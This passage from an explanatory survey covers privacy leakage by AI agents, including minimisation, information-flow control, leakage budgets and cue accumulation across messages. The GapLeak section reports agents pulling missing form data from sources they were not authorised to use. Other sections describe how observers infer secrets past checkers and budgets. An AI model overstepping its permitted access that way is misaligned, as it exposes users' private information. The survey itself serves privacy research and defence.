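In the main test, the broker made the results worse. The agents often couldn't fit its answer into their plans, and these failures rose from 102 with MNC alone to 293 with the budget and the broker. A broker seems worthwhile when the recipient needs private evidence, but not for tasks that a simple receipt can handle.

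### How far the MNC results apply

All three models in the main test have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. A more capable agent might complete more tasks under every method, and its messages might leak secrets in different ways. The cases are artificial, and the five attackers don't represent every observer. A decoder trained on one model's answers, like the decoders that recovered secret numbers from lists, might find a signal that all five missed.

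The method also depends on the developer's list of candidates. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a model can find the least revealing message it could write. A developer can easily list the useful kinds of reply about a meeting, but nobody could list in advance every useful way to ask a landlord for more time to pay the rent, so the list may omit the best wording. The risk estimate can also be wrong. For example, it may rate three busy mornings as harmless if it doesn't account for dialysis timetables.

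A smaller test suggests that MNC works best when a message resembles a form. In 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak*, software that looked for private values found none in the agents' internal messages. Every task succeeded when software assembled the message directly from the permitted fields, but only 64% did when a model wrote the permitted content in its own words, because the model made formatting and copying mistakes.

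### Removing details before the model sees them

MNC assumes that the agent already has the private information. Data minimisation starts earlier, by limiting what the model receives. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2026) defines the best prompt as the most private version that still gives an equally good answer.

Their software finds the sensitive details in a prompt and can keep each one, make it more general or delete it. It begins with the most private version it can make and restores detail step by step until the answer is good enough. For example, when a user asked for help planning a trip in India, the software kept the travel dates but changed Hyderabad to "a major city in South India".

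How much sensitive detail a prompt must reveal depends on the model that answers it. For open-ended prompts, GPT-5 needed 5.7% of the sensitive details in their original form, and the software could delete 85.7% and generalise the remaining 8.6%. The very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 69.7% of them unchanged. A more capable model can do the same task with less information, though it can probably also infer more from what it receives.

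The search is better for measuring oversharing than for preventing it, because it judges each version against the model's answer to the original prompt. If an outside company runs the model, it has already received that prompt in full. A practical tool would have to predict which details are necessary, and the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested did this poorly. They tended to generalise details that could have been deleted. The search also deals only with details it recognises as sensitive, so it can miss other cues.

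Withholding information can also lead an agent to look for it elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) asked web agents to fill in forms without giving them all the necessary information. A person would probably leave such a field blank, but the agents often took the answer from a source they could reach but weren't authorised to use. Across six models, on tasks in recruitment, shopping, travel and healthcare, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. Supplying the missing information cut that rate by more than half. Instructions to use only authorised sources helped somewhat, but the agents then often completed fewer tasks. Data minimisation for agents therefore also requires limits on what they can look up.

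### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow control labels private data and follows it through a system. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built FlowSeal, a version for AI assistants. Each protected record has a label naming its owner and permitted recipients. When the assistant reads the record, software marks the assistant's working memory, and anything the assistant then writes inherits the mark. A summary of two records requires permission for both.

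Before the agent sends or shares anything, code outside the model checks the destination. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks those to forbidden ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate checker model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient through these channels unless the checker makes a mistake. The checker still has to judge whether a text reveals anything indirectly, so the proof doesn't remove the problem of inference.

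In the paper's tests, FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defences. But none of these tasks required private information. One was to give general advice on supporting a co-parent's mental wellness.

Maria's meeting would be harder for the checker, which is instructed to block any text derived from a protected record. If her calendar is protected, that includes "Tuesday at ten works". Maria could authorise her colleague to receive the record, but that permission would cover the whole calendar as well as the single slot. MNC can distinguish the two because somebody has listed them in advance as separate messages.

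## How separate messages add up

An observer can learn a secret from an assistant's messages even if a checker approves every one, because the clues add up. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria has a serious illness. Over two months, her assistant sends him five messages. It turns down a breakfast meeting, shortens a work trip, asks for a later deadline, orders a low-salt lunch and suggests a call instead of a visit. Suppose also that each message is three times as likely if Maria is ill as if she is well.

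| Messages received | Odds that Maria is ill | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

A checker that blocked a message only if it could raise a 1% suspicion above 5% would pass all five, since each one alone raises that suspicion to 2.9%. The fifth message is no more revealing than the first, but it adds 26 percentage points instead of two because the colleague is already suspicious when he reads it.

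Multiplying the ratios assumes that the messages are independent given the fact, which means that among people who are ill, one message makes the others neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among people who are well. Real messages often overlap. Somebody who turns down one breakfast meeting because they hate early starts will probably turn down the next one too, so the second refusal adds little evidence. An exact repeat has a ratio of 1 and adds none. If the first message had a ratio of 3 and each later one added only a factor of 1.5, the colleague would put the chance of illness at 13% after five messages.

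Messages can also reveal more together than their separate likelihood ratios suggest. Being busy on a Monday afternoon is weak evidence of dialysis, and so is being busy on a Wednesday or Friday afternoon, but all three together are much stronger evidence because they match a common dialysis schedule.

### Combining the results of several tools

An agent can combine cues itself and state the conclusion. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 420 invented cases. In half, several tools returned harmless facts that together pointed to something sensitive, such as a pregnancy. The other half added a fact that suggested an innocent explanation, such as a profile showing that the patient was a father.

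Eight models received all the tool results at once and answered the user's request. In the revealing cases, their answers mentioned or used the sensitive conclusion 90.24% of the time on average. The models also treated 32.86% of the innocent cases as sensitive, so some of them were drawing conclusions without enough evidence.

The researchers then added a privacy prompt that told the models to use as little data as possible, not to draw sensitive conclusions from harmless facts, and to check their answers. Average leakage fell to 46.58%, but the effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went from the highest leakage, 94.76%, to the lowest, 23.53%, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct still leaked in 80.95% of cases. The larger model's ability to connect facts apparently also helped it follow the instruction not to draw sensitive conclusions from them.

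The 90.24% is a worst-case figure. The models received the data with instructions to use it, whereas a real agent might never look up much of it. Also, the first reader of the answer may be the user, who often already knows the secret.

### Memory that draws out more

An assistant's memory collects cues and can also change what the user says next. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users with 24 personal attributes each, taken from real responses to a US Census Bureau survey. A language model played each user and asked an assistant for help in 80 sessions. The assistant summarised every session, but it could read the earlier summaries in only one of two conditions. In both, a model later tried to infer the attributes from all the summaries, so any difference between the conditions had to come from the conversations.

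With all four models tested, the summaries revealed more by the later sessions when the assistant could read them than when it couldn't, and this gap generally kept growing. Memory also made the assistant's replies more helpful and more consistent with what the user had said.

In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. The assistant takes this for granted in a later session, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the new summary includes both. Users' opening messages stated personal attributes about equally often whether or not the assistant could read its memory. After the assistant had replied, users stated an attribute in 18.5% of their messages when it could read its memory and in 12.1% when it could not. Memory mainly led users to state directly attributes they had already hinted at, which made up most of the additional first-time statements.

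To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. Newly inferred attributes fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. First-time statements fell about 2.3 times as much as the effect on the user's next message alone would predict, which suggests that each mention also led to later mentions.

To reduce this leakage, the researchers gave the assistant a short instruction not to state, assume or ask about a personal attribute unless the user raised it. In the two models they tried it on, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and most of the gain in quality remained. Anonymising the stored summaries removed most of the gain in consistency.

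People may confirm or correct an assistant less readily than simulated users do. But in a pilot with eight people, the model also inferred more new attributes about every participant when memory was on than when it was off. The study measures what someone could learn from the complete record, which is much more than the recipient of a single email would see.

### Failures over a series of tasks

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, gave agents 986 series of four to eight tasks involving a user's email, calendar and notes. They describe three kinds of privacy failure:

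- The agent sends the protected fact, or more detail than the task requires.
- It puts information where too many people can see it, such as a calendar description or a group thread.
- It leaves out the fact but gives enough context for recipients to deduce it from what they already know.

Filters that check the finished text have particular trouble with deductions from context, which can include a message's timing. If a colleague knows that professional exam results came out at noon, and the user's agent cancels a celebration dinner at 12:05, the colleague can guess the result. The same message a week earlier would have revealed much less.

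Without a defence, the six models in the study completed between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual tasks without a detected privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole series. Multiplication explains most of this drop, since if failures were independent, the lowest and highest single-task rates would give about 10% and 51% for a series of six. A long-running agent therefore has many chances to fail, but the result doesn't show that earlier messages made later ones more revealing.

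The defence in *PrivacyFlow* accounts for earlier messages. Before acting, the agent works out where each piece of information came from and what the recipient already knows, then simulates what the recipient could infer. It may send less, block the action or ask the user. The defence raised the share of series without a detected failure by 22.1 to 55.2 percentage points. A basic privacy prompt changed the share of individual tasks without a failure by at most 3.2 points. The drawback of the defence is that users have to make some of the decisions themselves.

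### Why some studies find little accumulation

However, most first-time disclosures in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* came early in the conversation. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested single agents, found that the length of an agent's run had only a weak effect on leakage.

These findings are consistent with the five-message example because they count protected values that an agent disclosed. Each value counts only once, when the agent first discloses it, and the agent probably discloses its least guarded values early. In the example, the assistant never names the illness, so the count stays at zero while the colleague's belief rises from 1% to 71%. If the assistant named the illness in its first message, the count would reach one and later messages would add almost nothing.

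Studies that measure an observer's belief do find that leakage grows over time. In *OCELOT*, Xie and Li (2026) had a model infer secrets from an agent's runs of up to 50 steps. With most of the defences that didn't track total leakage, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. By then, the observer's best guess was 16 times as probable as at the start. This measure includes details that the agent stated outright, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cues.

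In the audit described earlier, Das and colleagues also tracked the attacker's belief at each turn. In conversations where the attacker learned a patient's mental health condition, its average belief in the correct answer was above the starting level at most turns. Looking only at successful attacks makes this result more likely, but the result still shows that belief can rise well before a conversation ends.

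### How a leakage budget works

A leakage budget limits the running total instead of each message. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the logs of the likelihood ratios

In the example, each message uses log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of the budget. A budget of 4 bits would allow two such messages. The assistant would have to change or withhold the third, which would leave the colleague at 8.3%.

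Xie and Li charge for the improvement in the observer's best guess:

charge in bits = log₂ (probability of the best guess afterwards ÷ probability of the best guess before)

To estimate this, the researchers had two language models read texts in which a private detail was intact, generalised, replaced, masked or missing. The models gave a probability for every possible value of the secret. The researchers took the higher of the two models' results in each case, then set an estimate for each type of detail and each way of editing it, intended to be high enough to cover 95% of cases.

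When an agent is about to send something, a small model marks the sensitive details and proposes edits. Ordinary code then looks up the number of bits assigned to each detail and multiplies it by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how trusted the recipient is. In the paper's illustration, a full name counts as 1.2 bits and a date of birth as 1.4 bits. Sending both to an airline, which needs them to issue a ticket, uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. Sending them to a less trusted travel broker would double that to 5.2 bits and exceed the budget.

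If a message would exceed the budget, the software tries stronger edits, from generalising a detail to deleting it. If no version both fits the budget and completes the task, the software blocks the message or asks the user.

On a benchmark of 500 runs, agents with OCELOT completed 91.3% of tasks and leaked 0.31 bits on average. Agents with an existing monitor that had been given a budget, but could only send a detail in full or block it, completed 78.4% and leaked 1.42 bits. Much of OCELOT's advantage therefore comes from being able to send a less detailed version. OCELOT increased running time by 18.3%, used 1.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and requires experts to write rules for each type of task.

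### Limiting leakage along a chain of agents

Some systems pass a request through several agents, each with private information of its own. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how much the final output can reveal. Suppose the agents' secrets are unrelated, and each agent's output carries at most ε of information about its own secret. They prove that the final output of N agents then carries at most:

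(2^N − 1) × ε

For five agents, the limit on total leakage is 31ε. The first agent's leakage counts 16 times toward that total and the last agent's counts once, so the paper recommends the strictest controls at the start of the chain.

Leakage doesn't have to grow this fast. If the agents' other inputs are also unrelated to the secrets, each agent can only pass on what it received and add its own leakage. The data-processing inequality then limits leakage to 5ε for five agents. But agents often work on documents about the same person, so their inputs and secrets may well be related.

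In an experiment with medical exam questions, average leakage in chains of LLaMA-7B models rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Asif and Amiri estimated leakage with a neural network that learned to tell real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. Training the agents with a penalty on this estimate reduced leakage to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five.

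This method needs access to a model's parameters, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. It also doesn't track how much information has been revealed across messages. Training can lower average leakage, but it won't stop an agent from revealing too much in a particular conversation.

### Charging for each word of an answer

In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate charges without simulating an observer. In their system, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger model run by an outside company sees only the question or a redacted version. The two models write the answer together, and the company is the observer.

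Older designs of this kind can leak through drafts. In one, the small model sends the company draft wording, which the larger model may reject. When the researchers hid a six-digit code in a document, the code never appeared in an answer, but rejected drafts revealed all six digits to the company in 5 of 48 sessions. The new system sends only the beginning of the answer that the user will see.

The user's device then limits what the answer itself reveals. For each token, it compares two sets of probabilities. One, p, comes from the company's reply alone, and the other, q, also takes the private document into account. In the simplest version, the charge is:

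charge = sum over all possible tokens of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose the company's model considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the private document raises "yes" to 90%. Choosing between them with the document uses about 0.37 nats of the answer's budget (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Once the budget runs out, the device chooses the remaining tokens without the private document. The user still gets a complete answer, but the rest may be generic.

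The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with every number hidden from the company. The smallest local model solved 41% of the problems alone and 83% with the larger model's help and an unlimited budget, compared with 92% when the company saw the whole problem. The answers used 52 to 72 nats on average, because worked solutions repeat the private numbers. Budgets of 16 nats or less helped very little, and 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain. A different method may be better for some tasks. When the company's model wrote a program and the user's device ran it with the real numbers, accuracy was 69% and the company learned nothing about those numbers.

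### Where budgets can fail

A privacy budget is only as reliable as its estimates of how much each message leaks. OCELOT's recorded total never exceeded its limit in 22,585 runs, but the code guarantees this even if the estimates are wrong. The estimates covered the actual leakage in 96.6% of cases when the observers were the models used to set them, but in only 92.1% when the observers were stronger models. An extra safety margin raised the second figure to 95.3%. The risk of error also adds up over a series of messages. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, the formal guarantee disappears after 20 estimates, though Xie and Li consider their estimates cautious in practice.

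The size of the budget also has to suit the secret. If an observer starts with two equally likely possibilities, learning the answer for certain counts as only 1 bit of leakage under OCELOT's formula. The 4-bit limit that Xie and Li use to compare systems would therefore allow an agent to reveal any such yes-or-no secret in full. The formula does even worse with the colleague's real starting beliefs. It counts the change in his best guess, from "not ill" at 99% to "ill" at 71%, as negative leakage.

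Outside knowledge is another difficulty. A colleague who already put the chance of illness at 10% would reach 90% after the first four messages, compared with 45% for one who started at 1%. Xie and Li found that more realistic starting beliefs changed the coverage of their charges by at most 1.2 percentage points, but no list of charges can include everything a particular colleague knows. The limit in *Answer-Only Disclosure* holds for any starting beliefs, but it limits only how much information the answer adds, and someone who is already nearly certain needs very little more.

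Recipients can also pool what they received. If Maria's assistant sent each of the five messages to a different colleague, each colleague would reach 2.9%, but together they could reach 71%. A separate budget for each colleague would not account for this. OCELOT uses one budget for all recipients in a task, which reduced the problem, but an attacker still named the correct secret in 11.9% of cases with data from eight recipients, compared with 1.2% with data from one. A shared budget also runs out sooner, even if the recipients never speak to one another.

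Starting a new budget for every task creates a similar gap, because a colleague who writes every week gets a new budget each time. Yuan and colleagues state that their budgets add up across answers. With a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code from one answer is at most 34%. Four such answers allow 16 nats, which is more than the 13.8 nats in the code, so the guarantee no longer protects the code. A lifetime budget would avoid this, but the assistant would eventually have to stop using the private information.

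Running out of budget can itself be a cue, like the informative refusals described earlier. Suppose that after four messages the assistant has used up its budget for 60% of people who are ill but only 10% of people who are well. A refusal at that point would raise the colleague's estimate of the chance of illness from 45% to 83%. OCELOT doesn't count what the refusal reveals, because a blocked message adds nothing to its total.

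Kaneko and colleagues saw a similar effect when simulated users declined to discuss an attribute. Users without health insurance declined more often than insured users, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered". A refusal therefore tended to reveal that an uninsured person had no cover, and it could also put a false entry in an insured person's record.

An assistant could avoid the signal by stopping after the same number of messages for everyone, but it would then withhold harmless answers. The limit in Yuan and colleagues' method instead covers the whole answer, including any change in wording when the budget runs out, but not how long the answer takes to arrive.
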